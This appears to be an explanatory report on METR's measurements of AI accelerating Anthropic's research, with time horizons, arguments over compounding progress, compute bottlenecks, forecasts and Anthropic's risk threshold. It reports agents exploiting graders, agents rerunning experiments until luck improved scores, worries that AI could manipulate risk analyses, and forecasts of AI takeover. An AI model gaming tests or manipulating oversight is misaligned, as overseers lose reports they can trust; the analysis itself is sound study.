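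A time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled people to do a task and records how long they take, then has an agent attempt the same task six times. After many tasks, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. A simple form is

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

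where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the time horizon and *k* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. If the horizon is two hours and *k* is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a 30-minute task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one.

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for two hours, or that it can do everything a person can do in that time. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to a project, and an experienced employee might need much less time.

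METR's original paper, from March 2025, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recently it has doubled about every four months, an eightfold increase each year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities are still improving exponentially. To keep measuring them, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than its original ones.

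Models did much worse on work that required judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, because a company needs to decide what to test and what it would learn from the answer, so this result supports METR's finding of limited autonomy. The continued growth in time horizons helps explain how AI could speed up research without directing it.

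Sayash Kapoor, who co-led the Princeton study, told MIT Technology Review that the more creative tests were a welcome change and that the models' weakness on open-ended work didn't surprise him. He also thought researchers needed to do much more work to understand these abilities.

Measurement is becoming harder partly because the old tasks are now too easy for the models. In May, when METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. Suppose the longest tasks in a collection take 16 hours, and a model passes 80% of them. By the formula above, its horizon is 64 hours if *k* is 1 and 256 hours if *k* is 0.5, and finding out which is right would require longer tasks.

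Longer tasks would help, but calibrating them takes a lot of skilled labour. Three people attempting a task that requires a month of full-time work would spend three months in total to produce one data point, and some might not finish. The alternative is to estimate how long people would take, which adds uncertainty.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an outside analysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version tested. The horizons themselves were less reliable, because an error in the human task times as large as the typical difference between people would change a ten-hour horizon to somewhere between about four and 23 hours. The trend could also be wrong if METR's human testers were stronger on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check without more data from METR.

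Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI. A model can therefore improve its horizon from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means a steady doubling time can hide a change in how fast models are improving.

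Agents that game their tests make measurement even harder. METR searches for runs in which an agent may have exploited the grader, and people review the suspicious ones. The model's estimated horizon is longer if METR counts such runs as successes than if it counts them as failures. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that its measurement depended heavily on how it chose to detect and treat these runs. Judgement tasks are less vulnerable to exploitation of a grading program, but they need expert human graders, who are slow and may disagree.

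### How far the results apply inside a laboratory

These studies used few open-ended projects. An agent that could succeed on 78% of questions like the two in the Princeton study would still fail both about one time in 20, so two failures can't rule out a fairly high success rate. Counting Epoch's task as a third independent failure only lowers the 78% figure to about 63%.

The evidence is stronger than these percentages suggest, because the agents weren't close to success and two different models with different scaffolds failed in similar ways on the TabPFN question. But the sample is still too small to show how well AI does across AI research as a whole, particularly on projects less original than a NeurIPS paper.

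The leaders of the Princeton study also had a view about the likely answer. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on recursive self-improvement and say they sought collaborators who disagreed with them. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approaches. These biases could have lowered the scores somewhat, but they don't explain why the agents' own AI reviewer also kept rejecting the papers.

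A more serious objection is that a frontier laboratory can spend far more. A cluster of 10,000 chips could use Epoch's 3,000 GPU-hours in 18 minutes. With more compute, an agent could test its ideas on larger models and repeat promising experiments. This probably wouldn't have helped the Claude agents in the Princeton study much, because they left much of their budget unused and the reviewers mainly criticised their choices. The objection is stronger for the GPT-5.6 Sol agent, which ran out of money.

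A laboratory could also run the same project many times and keep the best result. If an agent succeeded once in 200 attempts, a thousand attempts at $3,000 each would cost $3 million and produce about five successes, which could be worth the money if the discovery was important. But if an AI reviewer approved every success and also 5% of the failures, people would still have to find the five good papers among about 55.

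It is unknown how well AI reviewers can tell good papers from bad ones. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents' reviewer reliably rejected bad papers, but it had no good papers to review, so it might have rejected those too. Spending more would help most on problems like the CIFAR-10 record, where a program can identify the best result.

The gap between public and internal models is harder to dismiss. The Princeton study mainly used Opus 4.8, while METR saw the scores of unreleased models at Anthropic several months later. Kirgis and colleagues say that Anthropic deliberately limited the public version of Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, and that this prevented them from testing the company's strongest model. If Epoch tested the same restricted version, Fable 5's failure may understate what Anthropic's staff could do with the model.

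The gap in general ability may have been small for at least two models. The two internal models that dprkay matched with public ones scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace. But the matching was guesswork, and a small gap in benchmark scores doesn't rule out a large gap in research ability, especially if the company restricts that ability before release.

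Data from inside other companies suggest that access to internal models doesn't close the gap between benchmarks and everyday research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with reports from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's reports and 41 times as long as those from Google's. The comparison is rough, because the companies' tasks differ from METR's and the benchmark figures are themselves estimates. It still counts against the idea that AI inside a laboratory must be far more autonomous than public tests suggest.

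METR's investigation also partly answers the objection, because Anthropic's staff had access to the company's internal models and METR still concluded that AI couldn't make the most important contributions alone. The public tests can't confirm that conclusion for the newest models, but they show the kinds of failure that could explain it.

These failures may not last long. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested newer models on work that Epoch's staff do regularly, including planning research projects. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the grading criteria on average. AI had failed every task in an earlier, smaller attempt by an Epoch researcher to automate his own job. The two attempts used different tasks, though, and work that meets two thirds of the criteria can still leave a person with a lot to fix. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluation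 with more papers and newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, which would show whether better models also abandon a failing approach.

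## The dispute over whether the acceleration will compound

Public agents still fail at open-ended research, but METR found nothing at Anthropic that would obviously stop its progress from speeding up further. Lorica reports that this finding covers the next year, and Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns. In this debate, a bottleneck is an input, such as experiment compute or data, whose scarcity limits progress no matter how much the other inputs grow.

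Outsiders can't check the finding, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could also have missed a bottleneck that doesn't matter yet. For example, if experiment compute becomes scarce only when researchers get fifty times as much work done, the scarcity would hardly show in the records of a company where they get perhaps ten times as much done. And even without a bottleneck, progress speeds up only if each improvement in the models makes the next one come sooner.

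The most discussed argument that the acceleration may be compounding came from Cotra on 6 November, the day after METR published. She had not seen the unredacted report. She starts with how much work AI must already be doing, then considers what happens if its contribution keeps growing.

### What a doubling implies about labour

Let *c* be the growth rate of training compute and *a* the growth rate of compute multipliers, both on a logarithmic scale so that they add. The old pace of progress is then *c* + *a*. If overall progress doubles while training compute grows as before, the multipliers have to grow *x* times as fast:

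*c* + *x* × *a* = 2 × (*c* + *a*), so *x* = 2 + *c*/*a*

Cotra thinks reasonable assumptions put *x* between 2.5 and 3, which means *c*/*a* is between 0.5 and 1. Her working range of 2 to 3 also allows for error in METR's estimates, including its guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Cotra weights labour and experiment compute equally, so discovering multipliers *x* times as fast takes *x*² times as much labour if experiment compute stays on its old path. The formula Greenblatt used in April gives labour slightly more weight, so the same speedup takes somewhat less labour.

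| Compute's growth relative to the multipliers' (*c*/*a*) | Speed-up in multipliers (*x*) | Labour uplift, equal weights | Labour uplift, Greenblatt's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 12.4 |

A month later, Anthropic's chief science officer gave some evidence about *c*/*a* in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), writing that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. If better algorithms produced most of the earlier progress, *c*/*a* is well below 1 and the uplift needed for a doubling is between about 4 and 6, before allowing for ideas getting harder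 to find.

Kaplan's statement makes AI's present contribution look somewhat smaller than Cotra's upper figures, which weakens one part of the case for rapid compounding. But it strengthens another part by making any further help from AI matter more. If AI doubles the growth of the multipliers, overall progress becomes 1.5 times as fast when *c*/*a* is 1, and 1.8 times as fast when it is 0.25.

But the ratio has to describe the period before the acceleration. Suppose compute and methods had contributed equally until October 2025, and the multipliers then began to grow three times as fast. Methods would now account for three quarters of progress and would appear to dominate in 2026, even though *c*/*a* had been 1. Kaplan's reference to recent years suggests that methods mattered more before the acceleration too. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes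 a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus as saying that gains in compute efficiency seem to be a very large component of the speed-up itself.

Measuring *a* is hard even with good data. Epoch AI warns that existing estimates of algorithmic progress rest on limited observations and doubtful statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of these assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold. Most of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data.

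Cotra then raises her estimate from a range of 4 to 9 to about 10, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute offset the rising difficulty of each new idea, and progress stayed steady. Once progress doubles, the difficulty rises faster, but the company can't hire people any faster. AI's contribution therefore has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. For example, if several months of faster progress have made the next idea require 20% more total research effort, and experiment compute is no higher than it would otherwise have been, labour has to be 1.2² = 1.44 times higher. A sevenfold uplift would then have to become a tenfold one.

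Cotra notes that her estimate agrees surprisingly well with the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff informally report from the company's internal models, but this agreement is weak support. In March the median answer in Anthropic's poll was about fourfold, so the reported uplift tripled in roughly seven months. Better models could explain some of this rise, but so could a different question or a different group of respondents. METR's 2025 trial also showed that people judge their own uplift badly, and METR had already objected to the small sample and the framing of Anthropic's February survey.

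Cotra's own estimate is also too uncertain for the agreement to mean much. Greenblatt's formula, taken literally, even gives a reason to doubt the twelvefold figure, because an uplift of 12 would make research on methods about 3.9 times as fast and overall progress nearly three times as fast, well above METR's 1.9. An uplift of less than 4 would be enough to produce the part of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI. The required uplift would be higher if ideas are getting harder to find, but no public evidence shows that it must be 12.

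### The extrapolation to superintelligence within a year

Cotra's forecast assumes that AI's help will keep increasing smoothly. About a year's worth of progress took AI from speeding up research modestly to doubling the overall pace. If another year's worth doubles the pace again, that doubling will take six months, because progress is now twice as fast. The next would take three months, the one after that six weeks, and so on. *Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Cotra's conclusion that these periods add up to one year, by the end of which capabilities would in theory be infinite.

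Cotra calls this extrapolation naive and doesn't expect infinite capabilities, because at some point a program can't be made much more efficient on the same chips. But she thinks that limit is very far away, and that the systems at the end of the process could easily overpower human civilisation. Häggström explains that she wants people to take the estimate seriously despite its simplifications, because it isn't clear whether a more realistic model would give an earlier or a later date.

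The date depends heavily on what a "year's worth" of progress means. Anthropic's index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards. If the pace doubles with every 15 points, the next doubling takes six months and the whole series takes a year, as in Cotra's version. But Anthropic's models gained about 29 points during the year in which AI's contribution became large. If each doubling requires that many points, the next one takes a year and the whole series takes two.

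Both versions extrapolate from a single doubling. They also imply that the pace rose continuously over the past year, but nostalgebraist pointed out a nearly straight line in Anthropic's scores, which shows the pace rising only once.

### The condition for compounding

For progress to keep speeding up, each gain in capability must raise research output by a larger factor than it raises the research needed for the next gain. Suppose doubling the compute multiplier lets a company do *g* times as much research each month, and the next doubling requires *h* times as much research as the last. The next doubling then takes *h*/*g* times as long.

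If *g* is 2 and *h* is 1.4, a doubling that takes six months is followed by one that takes 4.2 months and another that takes 2.9. The whole series, however many doublings it contains, fits into about 20 months. If *h* is 3 instead, the doublings take 6, 9 and 13.5 months. The models still improve, but progress slows down, even if AI is doing all of the research.

Researchers usually express the condition with a parameter called *r*. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a common way to estimate it:

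*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If efficiency doubles twice while the inputs double once, *r* is 2, which corresponds to an *h* of about 1.4. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling its efficiency doubles the research it can do. Progress then speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if *r* is below 1.

A large uplift today doesn't show that *r* is above 1. If a company acquired an AI that made its researchers ten times as productive, but the AI never improved, research would speed up immediately and then slow down as ideas got harder to find. Compounding depends on how much more useful the next model is to the people or agents who will build the one after it.

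In his response to METR's findings, Davidson divides this feedback loop into three steps. Higher scores on the capabilities index must produce more research labour, more labour must produce more total research effort, and more effort must produce higher scores. He changed his mind most about the first step, because a moderate rise in scores had come with a large rise in how much research AI could do. He became slightly more confident that more effort leads to higher scores, since some of the recent speed-up seems to have come from research getting easier with reinforcement learning.

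Davidson changed his mind least about whether more labour can keep raising total effort when compute is limited. He thought a roughly twofold speed-up without a visible compute bottleneck ruled out the strongest bottleneck theories that economists had defended, but not theories in which compute becomes a constraint later, which he had always found more plausible. In his first version, published on 12 November, he called an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". In a revised version six days later, he stressed more strongly that the new evidence had made an explosion more likely as well as bringing full automation closer.

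### Whether experiment compute will limit progress

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) relates labour to experiment compute with the same kind of formula that Kwa used for code and other work:

*F* = [*γ* × *K*^*ρ* + (1 − *γ*) × *L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *F* is total research effort, *K* is experiment compute, *L* is labour and *γ* is the weight on compute. When the elasticity *σ* is 1, the formula reduces to a product of powers like Cotra's. When it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute caps research effort, however much labour the company has.

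The table shows research effort relative to its old level if compute is fixed and the two inputs have equal weight.

| Elasticity (*σ*) | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | None |

This helps explain why METR's findings could rule out a severe bottleneck but not one that appears later. If AI alone made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, and *c*/*a* was 0.5, the multipliers had to grow about 2.05 times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labour could produce that increase. But elasticities of 0.8 and 1 give similar results with ten times the labour and very different ones with a thousand times. We can't yet distinguish well between 0.8 and 1 from Anthropic's experience, and the difference may decide whether progress keeps accelerating.

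A strong bottleneck theory, in which neither compute nor labour can replace the other, may predict a large speed-up today that ends abruptly, rather than a small one. Research compute at AI companies has grown much faster than their staff for years, so under this theory labour should now be the scarce input. Adding AI labour should then speed up research considerably until compute becomes scarce again.

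The formula above also treats compute for experiments as fixed, but Anthropic's probably wasn't. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if AI made researchers much more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more chips for experiments, since new ideas are only useful if they can be tested. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but compute for experiments is a separate input. After accounting for it, the paper concludes that AI caused less than half of the acceleration.

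Greenblatt's formula shows how this could happen. For the multipliers to grow 2.5 times as fast, the labour uplift must be 5.3 if experiment compute follows its old path, but only 2.5 if compute also rises to 2.5 times that path. In the second case, labour accounts for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, and compute for 45%. If METR's 80% covers labour and compute together, AI's share of the whole acceleration is 0.55 × 80%, or 44%.

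Tadepalli's argument shows what Anthropic had a reason to do, but not that it did it. The company would have needed far more chips than it had been on course to have, or had to take them from other uses. METR saw a lot of internal data, and may have considered this possibility in material it couldn't publish. But if Tadepalli is right, the past year is weaker evidence of what AI labour can do alone, and further acceleration depends on buying chips, which takes much longer than starting more copies of a model.

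O’Shei (2026) makes a broader objection in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*. O’Shei, who teaches mobile software development at Université Paris 8, accepts that agents can write scripts and debug failures in hours instead of days. But he argues that a company still needs cluster time, power and clean data to test an idea, so faster labour only shifts the bottleneck to its hardware and to the people and software that verify results. He regards METR's doubling as evidence that AI tools are useful to Anthropic's teams, which is a much weaker claim than self-improvement without friction.

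AI researchers have expressed the same concern. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, interviewers asked them to imagine a sudden abundance of cognitive labour and estimate how quickly it would produce several years of normal progress. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said that extra labour wouldn't produce an enormous speed-up because compute was already a bottleneck, with a backlog of experiments waiting to run. These researchers know what delays their experiments now, but they have no experience of a laboratory with ten or a hundred times as much labour, where somebody could spend a week reducing the compute an experiment needs before running it.

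The main reply to the compute argument is that a better training method gives the same result with less calculation, so a laboratory can test more ideas on the same chips. Agents might also stop bad experiments earlier or learn more from small ones. METR's doubling suggests that such savings, or additional chips, have been enough so far. O'Shei's argument is more persuasive about the next few doublings, which would require the savings to keep growing.

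AIs that do research also need chips to run on. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* treats the supply of AI labour as depending on the compute a company sets aside for running models, the models' efficiency and the cost of running each one. More compute for agents can therefore mean less for experiments. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites OpenAI figures that suggest how fast the use of agents is growing. Among the company's researchers, the heaviest tenth of AI users went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 worth by the end of August.

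Companies could overcome the compute shortage for a while by spending more. Before METR's investigation, Todd described a loop in which better models earn more revenue, which pays for more compute. Epoch AI points out that most of the world's AI compute is outside the leading laboratories, so they have been able to expand faster than the total supply by taking a larger share of it. Once they have most of it, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips and builds data centres. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up that construction and chip production would require dramatic economic changes. Epoch AI expects the laboratories to reach this limit within a few years, which would be too late to stop the explosion Cotra describes but early enough to affect a slower one.

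### Whether ideas are getting harder too quickly

The other way the loop could break is if each new idea requires more research effort than improved AI can supply. *r* already includes diminishing returns, but estimates of it may be too high because they come from a time when training runs were growing.

Some methods work much better at large scale. In Davidson's hypothetical example, mixture of experts, a design in which only part of a model is active at a time, makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and four times as efficient in one of 10^25. A company that discovers the method and then expands its training runs will credit the whole fourfold gain to the algorithm. During an explosion driven by software, compute would hardly grow between discoveries, so the company might get little more than the smaller gain.

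Davidson thinks the error is usually small, because companies probably remeasure their progress every few months. In another invented example, a company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would need 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so the apparent gain in efficiency is about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company should train a smaller model with the new methods and only 10^25 operations. If the old methods need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that smaller model, the true gain is 2.5-fold.

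The correction matters even with these numbers. On a logarithmic scale, a 2.5-fold gain is about three quarters as large as a 3.3-fold one, so an estimated *r* of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9, from just above the threshold to just below it. An *r* of 2 would stay well above it. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data needed for the calculation, which would be much more informative than another survey of their employees.

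Patel expects AI to find plenty of ideas. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI has done best at, where persistence and knowledge of neighbouring fields are enough to solve a well-defined problem. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or founding new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, without being able to do either. He thinks this kind of problem-solving is even more valuable in AI research, because a company wants a method that works, whether or not a theory explains it.

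Patel also cites the researcher Sholto Douglas, who told him that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Many researchers had already seen the value of attention, the mechanism transformers use to connect distant parts of a text. If the existing literature contains many other useful combinations of ideas that no one has noticed, persistent agents could find them without being especially good at choosing research directions.

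The comparison with mathematics is weakest where experiments are slow. A computer can check a proof quickly and with certainty, while a company may need thousands of chip-hours to find out whether a training method works, and random variation can make a bad method look good. The agents in Epoch AI's October test failed in almost exactly this way, repeating similar runs until luck improved the score. AI's success in mathematics is good evidence that it can solve well-defined problems on a large scale, but AI research has fewer such problems than Patel's analogy implies.

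### Forecasts after METR's report

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had published AI 2027, a scenario in which people lose control of AI in late 2027. Less than three months before METR's report, even the group's most aggressive forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The group defines this as roughly the point where a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI.

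On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November 2026. All the forecasters now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

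| Method | Predicted arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the gain in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use Davidson's simple model, assuming a software explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
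| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Several of these methods assume no further acceleration. Extrapolating the growth in research taste, for instance, gives a date in 2027 even if growth continues at its current pace. Someone can therefore accept the group's dates and still doubt that progress will compound. The methods agree fairly well, but they share much of their evidence, including METR's estimate, employees' reports and Anthropic's ratings of its own research, so an error in METR's 80% attribution would move several dates at once.

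The earliest date deserves the most doubt. To get February 2027, the group ran its model with many settings and discarded every run that didn't reach a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. The remaining runs were very unlikely under the model. In the middle one, AI already had the research taste of a typical human researcher in September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the poor choices that public agents made in the Princeton study. When Lifland and colleagues also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted dates became later. They investigated why their model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

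Even this group expects experiment compute to matter. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that limiting companies to using 15% of their compute for improving capabilities, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. The limit would cause little delay if labour could easily replace compute.

METR's result was also higher than Greenblatt had forecast. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Under his April formula, that range corresponds to a labour uplift of about 1.4 to 2, while a 1.7-fold speed-up corresponds to about 3.7. He may still be right, because METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that, its contribution would be about 1.24, which is within his range. Despite his lower forecast, Greenblatt helped Cotra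 with the modelling for her essay. Anthropic had already moved some way towards METR's figure about six weeks earlier, when its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5.

Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, now puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three and thinks it more likely than not within three years, according to a statement Häggström quotes. Like Cotra, he reasons from a 70% increase in the pace of progress to researchers who work perhaps ten times as fast. He cites METR's research as the main recent influence on his view.

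Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, went further in three days of public talks and an interview with Patel. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Christiano thinks that AI progress is on course to become very rapid very soon, that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and that companies should pause until alignment and security are much better. He presents a takeover as a serious possibility rather than a forecast. Patel revised his own view less. Earlier in the year he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects AI that matches the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could plausibly arrive in 2027.

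Mowshowitz changed his mind very little, because he thought Anthropic's and OpenAI's earlier statements had already justified most of the update. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Unless there is a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility. He notes that a small change in how quickly an exponential process accelerates can greatly change the timing of events.

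Suppose, in the simple model of compounding, that the next doubling of the compute multiplier takes six months. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the whole series takes a year. If each takes 90% as long, the series takes five years. If each takes even slightly longer than the last, there is no runaway progress.

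## Anthropic's risk threshold and what the company did next

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. It includes an acceleration threshold, which is how much AI must speed up Anthropic's research before the company treats the speed-up as a serious warning. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, although people were still directing its research.

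### How Anthropic defines the threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, gives two tests for AI that automates research, and passing either is enough. The first is whether models could replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is the acceleration threshold, which depends on how fast the models are improving.

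To meet the acceleration threshold, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling in how fast its models' overall capabilities improve. The new pace must be twice what the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest pace it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI helped much. Automation, rather than extra staff or compute, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also look likely to produce even greater acceleration if it continues.

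Anthropic illustrates the doubling with an example in which training compute triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, one year brings two years' progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If compute still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which would take three years at the usual rate. Anthropic therefore warns that doubling the pace is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity.

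Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July. The July revision addresses the case where a company's overall progress is level or slowing but would be much slower without AI. Suppose ideas became so hard to find that Anthropic's pace would have halved, but AI kept it level. AI would have doubled the pace, but Anthropic wouldn't consider the threshold met, because steady progress gives little reason to expect runaway progress. The company wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and admits that this has been hard to turn into a workable definition.

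This exclusion means that AI could take over much of the research without triggering the acceleration threshold. A laboratory can also double its pace while people still choose every research direction, which is why Anthropic could meet the threshold when METR found that AI couldn't make the most important contributions alone. The company doesn't think it is near the first test either. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it reported on 9 November that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not seem close to replacing its research staff.

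### What Anthropic has to do once it meets the threshold

Before February 2026, meeting a threshold could have stopped development at Anthropic. According to Semafor, the old policy was to stop training a sufficiently capable AI unless the company could be certain that the AI would be safe. Anthropic replaced this pledge with more flexible responses. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's personal post, says that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

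Anthropic now distinguishes between what it plans to do by itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plan at this threshold has five parts:

| Plan | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|
| Security research | Complete ambitious "moonshot" projects to protect itself from the world's best-resourced attackers |
| "Eyes on everything" | Log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by AI systems |
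| Alignment assessments | Test Claude's tendencies systematically, partly by studying the model's internal workings |
| Tests of safeguards | Become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes combined |
| Risk reports | Publish progress on all of this, with at least one independent outside review |

The logs are particularly important for overseeing the AI systems that help with research. Zinner quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude speeds up its work, until people find those processes hard to understand and control. With complete logs, staff could reconstruct what an agent had done, but if they rely on another AI to read the logs, they also need some reason to trust that AI. Anthropic recognises this problem in its recommendations for the industry, where it calls for very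 high standards of evidence because AI may come to do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and could manipulate the results.

Those recommendations are much more demanding than the company's own plan. Anthropic thinks a developer at this threshold should be able to argue convincingly that neither a top-tier state nor a malicious insider, including its own chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also show that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own. But Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard if others don't.

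Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. The first is that it has a "highly capable" model, or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of a catastrophe, or no longer had a significant lead. The second is that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic would then wait until it matched them. Neither situation clearly applied in November 2026. OpenAI was also reporting early signs of recursive self-improvement, so Anthropic could hardly be sure of a lead, and nobody had shown that every competitor had strong safety measures. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but this leaves the decision to its management.

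The company's November announcement also makes one of its duties ambiguous. Anthropic must get a full outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses the threshold for automated research. But it declared the threshold met because of progress it expected, without naming a model that had crossed it. FutureSearch, which is forecasting whether Anthropic will formally declare that a model has crossed the threshold before 21 May 2027, treats the announcement as a strong precursor but doesn't consider the question settled. On a strict reading, the duty might not apply until Anthropic names a model. That would defeat much of the purpose of acting on expected progress, and the company's plan for this threshold includes an outside review anyway. Anthropic has to publish a risk report every three to six months, so the next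 one is due by mid-February 2027.

### The August risk report and METR's review

Anthropic had last formally applied the threshold in its August 2026 risk report, which covers its models up to 15 July. The company rated the risk from automated research as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, describes this rating as noticeably less confident than before, because the company's best tests had become too easy for its models.

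Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code the company merged, and AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, but believed AI had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz, who had once doubted the value of these reports, praised this one because Anthropic had disclosed some alarming information that it could have kept to itself.

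METR read the private version of the report and agreed with Anthropic that the chance of a catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought the company had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then. METR also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted by Chan and Huamani). The wording "less than a factor of 2" was technically consistent with METR's figure of 1.97, but readers could just as easily take it to mean 1.3, which is much further from the threshold.

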